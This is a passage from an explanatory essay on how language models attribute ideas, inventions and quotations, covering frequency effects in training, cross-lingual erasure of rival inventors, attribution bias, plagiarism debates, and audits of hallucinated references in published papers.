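If the ten pages had been independent, the same arithmetic would give 59,049/500, or about 118 to 1 in favour, and it would be sensible to check the date on the thesis. The thesis outweighs the pages because its date is hard to get wrong and the pages mostly repeat one source, not merely because the thesis is a primary source. A document of doubtful date, or one that contains only a vaguely similar idea, would deserve a ratio much closer to 1. Rosenblatt's early use of the phrase "back-propagating" is this weaker kind of evidence if the question is about the calculation.

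Even a solid record can leave the origin of an idea uncertain. Linnainmaa's thesis does not rule out credit for Ostrowski, and the Knoxville clipping shows only that the insanity saying existed by October 1981. The woman at the meeting may have coined it that evening, but a Narcotics Anonymous version appeared in print a month later in different words, which makes it more likely that she was repeating something already in circulation. Quote Investigator infers that the line came from one of the twelve-step fellowships, where members value anonymity, and names no author. The idea is older than the wording. In 1955 the psychologist George Kelly defined a disorder as any personal construction that someone keeps using "in spite of consistent invalidation".

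The clipping doesn't strictly rule out Einstein either, since he could have said the line before 1955. The case against him is that nobody has found a record of him saying it, which is evidence only to the extent that a search would have turned one up. Scholars have gone through his papers and recorded remarks for decades, so if the line were his, someone would very probably have found it. Nobody kept transcripts of recovery meetings in the 1970s, so the lack of an earlier record from one is hardly evidence that the line wasn't said there.

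## Which names models recall and which they leave out

One dated thesis can be better evidence than ten web pages that copied each other, but training gives a language model no rule for weighing sources this way. Training adjusts the model to predict text, so ten pages crediting Hinton with backpropagation push it towards "Hinton" ten times, even if nine of them copied the tenth. Developers usually remove exact duplicates beforehand, but reworded copies remain.

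The arithmetic of training shows what the model ends up estimating. Take every passage in the training text that completes the words "backpropagation was invented by", and let $p(a)$ be the share that continue with the name $a$. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model gives that name. Training pushes down the average penalty

$$-\sum_a p(a) \log q(a)$$

which is smallest when $q(a) = p(a)$ for every name. A perfectly trained model would therefore be calibrated about what the next writer will write, which isn't the same as who was first. If nine writers in ten name Hinton, the model should name him nine times in ten, although Hinton himself rejects the claim. Developers later train models on how to answer questions, and this can change the answer, but the associations between names and ideas come mostly from the first stage.

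### Frequency and fame

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how closely recall follows frequency in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They took 1,197 facts in twelve languages, such as Paris being the capital of France, and counted the training documents that contain both halves of each fact. The logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. The count was less reliable for predicting whether the model would recall a particular fact. The best cut-off classified between 60% and 84% of facts correctly, depending on the language. Some of the errors occurred because the model had learned rare facts in English and carried them over to other languages.

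Frequency also affects how a model stores a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that once the subjects and objects in a type of fact appear together often enough, the model is very likely to form a simple linear map from subject to object, even early in training.

Larger models need fewer mentions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and fitted the curve

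$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in the model, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve explains 60% of the variation across 16 models. Near the middle of the curve, the result rises by roughly 0.22 when the model is ten times larger and by about 0.08 when the literature is ten times larger. At those rates, a model would have to be about ten times larger to do equally well on a topic with a thousandth of the literature. This is a rough estimate, since $S$ counts publications in a database rather than passages in the training text.

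An obscure claimant, such as Linnainmaa for backpropagation, is even harder for a model to recall when a famous one exists. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent facts suppress recall of related but rarer ones. Models also tend to name prominent scholars in the references they invent. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that they generally kept to memorised answers about frequent subjects even when the prompt contradicted them, though the effect differed between some models.

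The name mentioned most often with an idea, like the name given to a discovery, mainly shows who made the idea known. Frequent mentions can even favor someone other than the person who first wrote the idea down, because the earliest author often wrote before the subject had an audience. For questions about capital cities, the most frequent answer is also the correct one, so benchmarks built from such facts give little idea of how well a model will handle contested attributions.

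The counts also depend on the language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled four models' answers to the same questions many times in several languages. It compared the answers using a distance that is zero when two languages produce the same answers equally often. The distance averaged 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), larger models were more accurate, but several with over 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages. In *PolyFact* (2026), von Rad, Arts and colleagues tried several training methods for making answers more consistent, and none was best on every measure.

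### Twenty-one disputed inventions in twelve languages

Russia honours Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio with an annual Radio Day, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. In June 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked eleven models about 21 disputes over inventions and discoveries for *Same question, different history* (2026). They asked about each dispute in an open form ("Who invented X?") and in a form that named two claimants, swapping the order of the names to cancel any preference for the one mentioned first. With translations into twelve languages, this made 1,380 questions. They put each question to each model five times and got 75,896 answers they could classify.

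A different language model then sorted the answers into three classes. Of the answers, 60.5% presented the credit as contested. Another 34.9% were partial, meaning that they named a main inventor along with at least one rival, or mentioned that credit is sometimes given differently. The remaining 4.6% were erasures, which named no rival and mentioned no dispute, even if they were hedged, as in "probably Banting".

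The 4.6% figure probably understates how often users see answers that leave out every rival. People who want to know who invented something will usually ask an open question, but only 252 of the 1,380 questions were open, and the rest named two claimants. Models left out every rival in 11.2% of answers to the open questions and 3.1% of answers to the others.

| Dispute | Share of questions that were open | Erasure | Partial | Contested |
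|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 1 in 3 | 23.6% | 35.5% | 40.9% |
| Liquid-fuel rocket | 1 in 7 | 16.2% | 57.9% | 25.9% |
| Airplane | 1 in 11 | 10.0% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Periodic table | 1 in 3 | 9.0% | 82.3% | 8.7% |
| Movable-type printing | 1 in 7 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 45.8% |
| Telephone | 1 in 7 | 1.7% | 35.3% | 62.9% |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (control) | 1 in 7 | 1.3% | 23.3% | 75.5% |
| Radio | 1 in 15 | 0.8% | 21.4% | 77.8% |
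| Calculus | 1 in 3 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Some of these rows are hard to compare because disputes with more claimants had more questions that named two of them. But insulin and calculus had the same mix of questions, and they are at opposite ends of the range. Guey and colleagues observe that erasure is common where a dominant English-speaking claimant has less prominent rivals, as Frederick Banting does in the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu over insulin. The periodic table doesn't fit that pattern, because its dominant claimant, Dmitri Mendeleev, was Russian. A simpler explanation may be that models mention a dispute when many people have written about the dispute itself, as they have about Newton and Leibniz, though the study did not test this.

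The study also did not grade whether the answers were right. Some of the 21 disputes are presumably closer than others, and naming Mendeleev with a brief mention of Lothar Meyer may be a good answer. Because all 21 topics have documented rivals, the study could not detect whether a model invents controversies.

### What changes with the language

For each claimant, the researchers compared answers in the language of the country most associated with the claim with answers in the other eleven languages. Popov appeared in 85% of Russian-language answers about radio and in 48% of answers in the other languages.

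| Claimant | Associated language | Named when asked in it | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Mansfield (magnetic resonance imaging, control) | English | 98% | 94% |
| Marconi (radio) | Italian | 100% | 98% |
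| Scheele (oxygen) | Swedish | 86% | 87% |
| Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68% | 69% |

Across all claimants, asking in the language associated with the claimant multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43), after adjusting for answer length, the form of the question and the claimant's prominence. An increase of that size would raise a mention rate of 50% to about 64%, but a rate of 98% only to 98.9%, which is why the language makes little difference for claimants like Marconi. The average gain was 6.3 percentage points. For open questions alone, the odds ratio was 3.01.

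Paulescu gained nothing when the question was asked in Romanian, even though his dispute has the highest erasure rate of the 21. Carl Wilhelm Scheele also gained nothing in Swedish. Popov's 37-point gain is the best illustration of the effect, but it is a poor guide to the usual size because the next-largest gain was 19 points.

Magnetic resonance imaging served as the control. Its three main claimants all have English as their associated language, so no language should favour one nation's claimant over another's. The researchers report little or no language effect for it, but in their full results Peter Mansfield gains 4 points in English, with a confidence interval of 2 to 5. A gain of 5 or 6 points for another claimant, such as Antonio Meucci's in Italian, is therefore hard to distinguish from whatever causes small differences in the control. The gains for Popov and Bi Sheng are much too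 large to explain this way.

Answer length can't explain the language effect. Longer answers have room for more names, but answers in a claimant's associated language were slightly shorter on average, at 666 tokens (word fragments) against 714. Length doesn't explain the differences between models very well either, although the researchers suggest that terse models erase more. Qwen3.6-plus wrote the second-longest answers, averaging 1,295 tokens, and erased rivals in 10.3% of them. GPT-5.3-chat averaged 207 tokens and erased rivals in 3.2%. Across the eleven models, the correlation between average length and erasure works out at about −0.08, which is practically zero. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the lengths are only roughly comparable.

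Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified the answers, and no human coders checked a sample. Neither model supplied the final label for its own answers. The two agreed on whether an answer named a given claimant 98.4% of the time, so the language results are fairly secure. They agreed on whether an answer was an erasure 97.0% of the time, but the 3.0% disagreement is large given that only about 4.5% of answers were erasures. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.60. The boundary between partial and contested answers was even less certain, so the figures of 60.5% and 34.9% are approximate.

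Differences between the texts written in each language are the obvious explanation for the language effect, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language, and adjusting for it barely reduced the effect (from an odds ratio of 1.59 to 1.50 in that analysis). Gains tended to be larger where there was official commemoration, such as stamps and statues, but the Korean printer Choe Yun-ui gained 11 points in Korean with no personal commemoration. Encyclopedia entries are a small part of what models learn from, and nobody has counted how often Russian and English training texts mention Popov in connection with radio. Models also replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the study can't separate the language in which a model recalls a name from the language in which it writes the answer.

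### Quotations without their authors

Attributing a quotation is a harder test of recall than attributing a famous invention, because a quotation can come from almost anyone, while most famous inventions have a short list of well-known candidates. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriBench, a test of whether models treat authors differently by race and gender.

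Models recall famous authors more easily, so the researchers first had to control for fame, which they measured as the logarithm of the number of Google results for an author's name. Their starting corpus of quotations is 82% White and 64% male by author, and its White men averaged about three times as many search results as its Black women. The researchers matched each author in the smallest group with an author of similar fame from every other group, and kept the same number of quotations from each. They repeated this 100 times, taking the authors in random order, and chose the best result. One version of the test has 7,964 quotations from Black and White men and women. Typical fame differs between these groups by less than half a percent, though matched individuals usually differ by a factor of about two. A second version has 7,656 quotations and compares Asian, Black, Latino and White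 authors.

When the researchers asked directly for the author, the best models were right for about 25% to 27% of the quotations in the first version. GPT-5.1 got 26.7%, and at least six of the eleven models were below 10%. The quoted authors are not mostly household names (the typical one has about 100,000 search results), so the low scores are not very surprising. When the researchers asked indirectly, by requesting a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written, GPT-5.1 named the right author only 13.0% of the time. Kimi-K2.5's score fell less, from 22.5% to 16.4%, which put it ahead of GPT-5.1.

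The models gave fewer names when asked indirectly, but those names were no more likely to be correct. This suggests that the models weren't holding back their weakest guesses, which would have made the fall welcome. Asked directly, GPT-5.1 named somebody for about 87% of the quotations and was right in 31% of those cases. Asked indirectly, it named somebody for only 42% and was again right in 31%. About 25% of the names Kimi-K2.5 gave were correct both times.

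Suppression means leaving out an author's name when authorship is relevant but the user hasn't asked for it. Berman and colleagues measured it with the indirect question. They counted answers that named nobody when the model had only the quotation. They also counted answers that didn't name the right author when the prompt listed five quotations with their authors, including the quotation in question.

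| Model | Quotation only: White men | Quotation only: Black women | Author supplied: White men | Author supplied: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 63.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 54.4% | 68.9% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8% | 40.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 29.1% | 42.1% | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 81.5% | 15.3% | 26.4% |

The quotation-only columns combine cases where a model knew the author but left the name out with cases where it didn't know the author and was right to omit the name. Omission rates fell sharply when the prompt supplied the name, although a list of authors may also hint that authorship matters. Every prompt told the model to answer in a single sentence, which leaves little room for a name nobody asked for. In a further test, the researchers added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the question, and every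 model almost always named the author when the prompt supplied it.

The differences between groups are consistent. In direct questions, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. Averaged over all models, the quotation-only omission rate was 10 points lower for White men than for White women or Black men, and 15 points lower than for Black women. Supplying the author nearly closed the gap between Black and White authors for the two best-known models, but other disparities remained. In the second version of the test, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for 12.1% of quotations by Asian authors, against 4.2% for White authors.

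It is less clear how far fame could still explain these differences. Search result counts for a name include everyone who has it, so authors with common names look more famous than they are. The researchers also counted names in a large body of training text and got similar rankings, but that method has the same weakness. Counting pages that contain both the author's name and the full quotation is a better check. Those counts were similar for Black and White men and women, so a difference in exposure is unlikely to explain the gaps between those groups. The check did not cover Asian or Latino authors.

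AttriBench also depends on the accuracy of its answer key, which comes from the quotation corpus, and quotation collections contain many misattributions. The researchers discarded quotations that the corpus listed under more than one author, which removed some errors but also most of the contested cases. They then checked 200 of the remaining attributions by hand and found two wrong, which is compatible with an error rate between about 0.3% and 3.6%. They don't say what they checked against. Checking other quotation websites could confirm Einstein's supposed line about insanity, while searching for dated documents would not. Even so, a few percent of wrong labels can't explain why models fail on three-quarters of the quotations.

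The low scores also reflect how the researchers ran the models. They switched reasoning off wherever they could and set it to the lowest level for GPT-OSS-120B, so the results measure quick recall without web search. Guey and colleagues likewise switched off reasoning in two of their eleven models, because long reasoning was using up the space for the answer. Nobody seems to have published a comparable quotation test on newer models, which may well do better when they can reason or search.

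### The charge of automated plagiarism

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel thinks models also leave out the people who originated ideas. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), he calls this "automated plagiarism", meaning misattribution that results from how models generate text, not from any researcher's intent. Others have extracted verbatim passages of training data from models, and he expects the same to happen with proofs and research ideas. A model keeps no record connecting its sentences to the documents behind them, so in general it can't reconstruct whom to credit. A researcher who asks a model whether a result is new may get the answer that no earlier source was found, and then announce the result as a discovery.

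Mossel concedes that models sometimes credit their sources and that nobody owes credit for common knowledge. He also argues that outsiders can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or retrieved it, because developers of the major commercial models don't publish their training data. That is a fair criticism of claims that a model has discovered something, but it also applies to his own charge of plagiarism. He predicts that much recent literature contains automated plagiarism but offers no measurement of it.

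In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they thought was open. They wanted to know the smallest number of checks that would exclude certain patterns from a code based on a network of $n$ points. After several wrong arguments, one of which cited an online discussion that never took place, the model produced an elegant proof that at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ checks are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan found a matching construction themselves, then learned that Noga Alon had posted the exact answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound.

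They later asked GPT-5 Pro, in a fresh conversation, whether it knew anything about the question, and it named Alon's paper. This resembles what happened with quotations, where models often left out an author they could name on request. But it is a single case, and they already knew there was a paper to find when they asked. An identical proof doesn't establish copying either, because the argument relies on a classical theorem that a second mathematician could have thought to use on their own, just as researchers repeatedly discovered backpropagation independently.

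Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, come closest to measuring how often models leave out their sources. They asked 13 experts to look for earlier versions of the ideas in 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledging the sources. The earlier work's authors confirmed the overlap. Showing that models are worse than people would also require an equally determined search through proposals written by humans.

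Copying can't explain everything that models produce. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Most experts had believed the conjecture, and there was no published disproof to copy. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) identify a novel step in the argument, but write that the argument also depends crucially on ideas that "may, at least in retrospect, be attributed to" three earlier groups of mathematicians. Alon, whose earlier proof GPT-5 had repeated without credit, called the new result "an outstanding achievement". A proof can evidently be new and still depend heavily on other people's ideas, so it is too simple to classify a model's work as either reasoning or plagiarism.

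Another reply is that the critics misunderstand what citations are for. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a researcher who asks a model to tidy up an argument and receives text that closely follows a 1975 article the researcher has never read. *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) objects that academic citations credit whoever published an idea first and have never recorded where an author got it. The first person to publish gets the credit even if they had little influence and others rediscovered the idea later.

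This reply is right about the convention, but the researcher should still cite the 1975 article if it was first, however the idea arrived. Guruswami and Gopalan likewise owed Alon a citation whether GPT-5 had memorised his proof or worked it out again. The reply removes the need to look inside the model before deciding whom to credit, but it leaves out the people who influenced a result without being first, and a model may draw on very many of them. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) asks whether ordinary citation can cope with hundreds or thousands of "hidden" contributors, or whether citing the model would be enough. Citing the model would show readers which tool the researcher used but would credit none of those people.

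*Provenance Anxiety* (2025) makes a different complaint, that Earp and colleagues don't distinguish between models that replace writers and models that assist them. It also points out that they used language models for their own article. However, they disclosed this in their acknowledgements, and a writer can disclose using a tool and still worry about the sources it leaves out.

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026), which calls for models to give proper credit, finds that research on their citations deals almost entirely with whether a source supports a claim. For now, users have to find the earlier author themselves, and Mossel recommends a careful literature search before claiming any result that a model supplied. Mathematicians already post failed searches by GPT-5 and other models on a website about Erdős's problems. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate"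 that nobody has published a solution. Its value depends on how reliably the model finds papers that do exist. GPT-5 gave Alon's proof without its source in one conversation, and GPT-5 Pro found the source in another.

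## References that do not exist

A hallucinated reference is a model's citation of a work that does not exist. A model may produce one when a user doubts an attribution and asks for a source. This is especially a problem for questions of priority, because the case for an early claimant can rest on a single dated document, as Linnainmaa's rests on his 1970 thesis. A model can just as easily cite a 1968 thesis that nobody wrote.

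### Writing a reference from memory

A model that answers from memory writes a reference as it writes any other text, by putting together fragments that are likely to follow one another. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process combines real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues that tend to occur together. Because references follow a strict format, the result looks complete even if the paper doesn't exist. Training also tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

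Language models get author names wrong more often than titles or years when they write references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models generate roughly 108,000 references on computer science topics, and checked them against the web and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. When a prompt asked for 15 references, the models got the title right in 11% to 40% of them, the year in 22% to 41%, and the authors in only 3% to 13%. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that.

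Arithmetic probably explains part of the difference. A year is one choice from a few dozen plausible values, whereas an author list is right only if every name in it is right. If a model independently got each name right 90% of the time, it would get a list of six names right only about 53% of the time ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$).

Models can also find the right paper and still get its authors wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, looked at references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the model had invented the others. The test accepted lists shortened with "et al.", so models could have avoided many of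 these errors by naming only the first author.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activity. A classifier trained on one field, such as the title, worked well for that field but did little better than guessing on the others. So the model they studied seems to have no single internal signal that marks a whole reference as invented. In principle, a system could use the separate signals to keep a title it has recalled well and leave out the author names.

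### What a false reference does to a claim about who was first

An invented work can add a false claimant to an idea's history or change the idea's date. A nonexistent 1968 paper on backpropagation would displace Linnainmaa's work as the earliest known evidence. Nobody could refute the claim by reading the paper, and the only warning would be that searches don't find it.

A reference that pairs a real title with the wrong authors credits one person's work to somebody else. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found a published reference to "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a real 2023 paper. The venue and identifier were correct, but the listed authors were David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who are all prominent in computing education but did not write the paper. A wrong year does less damage in most fields, but in a dispute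 over who had an idea first, it can reverse the order of the claimants.

A model may also cite a real work that doesn't support the claim. It could cite Rosenblatt's book from the early 1960s as the source of modern backpropagation and get every bibliographic detail right. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 reached expert level on an orthopaedic exam, yet a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, and these accompanied right answers as well as wrong ones. So a bad reference is a reason to look for a better source, but only weak evidence that the model has named the wrong person.

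Denny and colleagues manually confirmed 30 hallucinated references in computing education papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen were wholly invented, and the other 17 attached false details to a real title. All 17 included invented author names. The sample probably overstates how common misattributed titles are, because the researchers chose nearly half of their candidates for having authors that didn't match the record.

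### Current models with and without search

Topaz and colleagues tested how well models recall references without search. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no known work. The five models released in 2026 did this in 35.3% of their responses and got every bibliographic field right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, at 54.6%.

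Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented. Declining is the right response when a model can't recall a reference, but it means a low rate of invention can come from either better recall or more caution. The test was also hard, because in 50 of the 69 passages the published reference was itself fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to recall.

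Search greatly lowers these rates when the model uses it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, gave models a tool for searching the statutes. All 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections of law, while some small models that seldom or never used the tool still invented around a fifth of the sections they cited. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented entries in lists of up to ten cardiology references. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of its references, all of them after the eleventh.

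In the most reliable designs, ordinary software writes the reference instead of the model. Aaron Tay (2025) describes one in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, where the database gives each retrieved passage an identifier and the model writes only that identifier beside its claim. The software checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document, then inserts the full record. The model can't invent an author this way, although it can still misdescribe what the document contains.

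Systems that search the open web and write out their own links do worse. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a link as hallucinated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 4.8% of links from eight models with search were hallucinated, as were 10.7% of links from two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have existed. The models were also older. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell below 1% for each.

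Search doesn't make a model's choice of sources balanced. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), GPT-5.1 chose citations for places in papers. The test was designed so that a third of the original citations contrasted with the text, but only about 10% of the model's did, with or without live search. If this carries over to disputed inventions, a model could support one claimant with entirely real references and leave out the papers that argue for a rival.

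### How many reach the published record

Authors check some references before they publish, so error rates for models don't measure how many false references get into print. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large indexes, used a language model to discard non-academic sources and fix garbled titles, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

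Some real references fail any such search, because of odd formatting or because no index covers them. The researchers therefore didn't label individual references as hallucinated. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. Their estimate uses a regression, but the idea is

$$H_t \approx (u_t - u_0) \times N_t$$

where $H_t$ is the number of hallucinated references in month $t$, $u_t$ is the share of references without a match, $u_0$ is the earlier baseline and $N_t$ is the total number of references. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024.

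| Archive | Contents | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references across the four archives in 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample, so the figure is less exact than it looks. Most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references among many good ones.

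Moderators and journals removed only a minority of the nonexistent references. Submissions that arXiv rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of accepted ones, but 78.8% of the nonexistent references still passed moderation. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

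### Who gets the credit

An invented reference can still list real people as authors. Zhao and colleagues found that authors listed in hallucinated arXiv references were 22.2% less likely to match an existing researcher than those listed in real ones. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

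Common names could explain part of this, because a profile that merges several people with the same name looks unusually productive. However, the researchers accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the named author's work. The result is also consistent with models' tendency to favor famous names in recall.

The real references in the affected papers were also more often to prominent authors than those in reference lists of the same length from the same field and month. Real references far outnumber invented ones in these papers. If models suggested many of the real ones, most of the shift in credit would come from references that pass every existence check.

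### Why two audits disagree

A second audit covers some of the same literature and reports far smaller numbers. Topaz and four colleagues from the 26-model study published it in *The Lancet* in May 2026, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes its method and results. The team checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, up to 18 February.

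Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is twice the *Lancet* total for more than three years. Growth over time doesn't explain the gap, because by late 2025 the rate in the *Lancet* audit was still only 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

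The main reason is probably that the audits could catch different kinds of references. The *Lancet* team checked references that carried an identifier, such as a PubMed number, and looked for identifiers that led to a different work, so it could not count invented references without one. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) adds that the team estimated how many of its flagged references were truly fabricated (91%, according to CIDRAP) but not how many fabrications it had missed. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so they could include references without identifiers, but anything besides fabrication that made titles harder to match after 2022 would also have raised their estimate.

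The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum and the larger figure as a rough estimate of the total. Both show a steep rise, but neither can prove that a model wrote any particular reference. The *Lancet* team also lists paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible cause.

### When the audit is wrong

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the rest of the paper, İlter re-examined the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), gives a fabrication rate of 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

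The original software read the references from PDF files. If a file was missing the space after an identifier, the software joined the identifier to the next word, and the lookup failed. It also treated fragments of tables as citations, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it labeled as phantoms turned out to be fabricated, and İlter could automatically confirm that 652 of them were real works. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the software had extracted nothing.

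The same problem could affect Zhao and colleagues' estimate, but only through errors that have become more common over time. Their baseline removes errors that stay constant, so a parser that mangles 1% of titles every year adds nothing to the excess. İlter's manual check found 79 blog posts, model descriptions and similar sources that his automatic rules had mistaken for scholarly works. If computer scientists now cite more of these, some could remain in the excess, although Zhao and colleagues tried to filter them out.

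İlter's rate of 0.14% is also less certain than its confidence interval (0.08% to 0.25%) suggests. The calculation treats references as independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. A different set of 50 papers could easily have given a rate several times higher or close to zero, so İlter's rate doesn't contradict the 0.39% for arXiv.

Some nonexistent references are older than the models. Tay traced one that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The citing papers were of poor quality and their dates may be wrong, but people have always merged two papers in memory or copied a garbled reference from someone else's list. Blaming models for every nonexistent reference would therefore overstate their effect, which is another reason to subtract a baseline.

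### What existence checks catch and miss

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had serious problems such as false authors or a title nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
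| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tool that caught the most nonexistent references also flagged half of the good ones. Incomplete databases are one cause of false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of legal references, the main database lacked about 10% of the real ones.

After a failed search, the probability that a reference is fabricated depends on where it came from. Suppose a database lacks 10% of real works and contains no invented ones. A failed search then multiplies the odds of fabrication by 10. For a reference in a published paper, the probability rises from 0.3% to about 3%. For a reference that a 2026 model wrote from memory, it rises from Topaz and colleagues' 35.3% to about 85%. A gap in the database is therefore the likelier explanation when an unfamiliar reference comes from a 1990s article, but not when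 it comes from a chatbot without search.

References that mix real and false details are the hardest to catch. İlter calls them chimeric, and they accounted for nine of the 13 fabricated references in his study. One cited a real paper, Self-Refine, with its correct identifier but an invented author list, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm the reference. An automatic comparison of author lists flagged only two of the nine. In five cases the altered title no longer led to the real paper, so there was no author list to compare.

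A language model with web search isn't a dependable checker either. *CiteAnchor* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on false citations with no recoverable source, which the model should have flagged without offering a correction. It did this for only 31.0% of them, compared with 92.4% for a system built for the purpose. An open-weight model often found the right paper but kept the false author list from the citation. When the question is who had an idea first, a checker has to compare every name and the year with the record, and somebody still has to read the work to see whether it contains the idea.

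### How false references return

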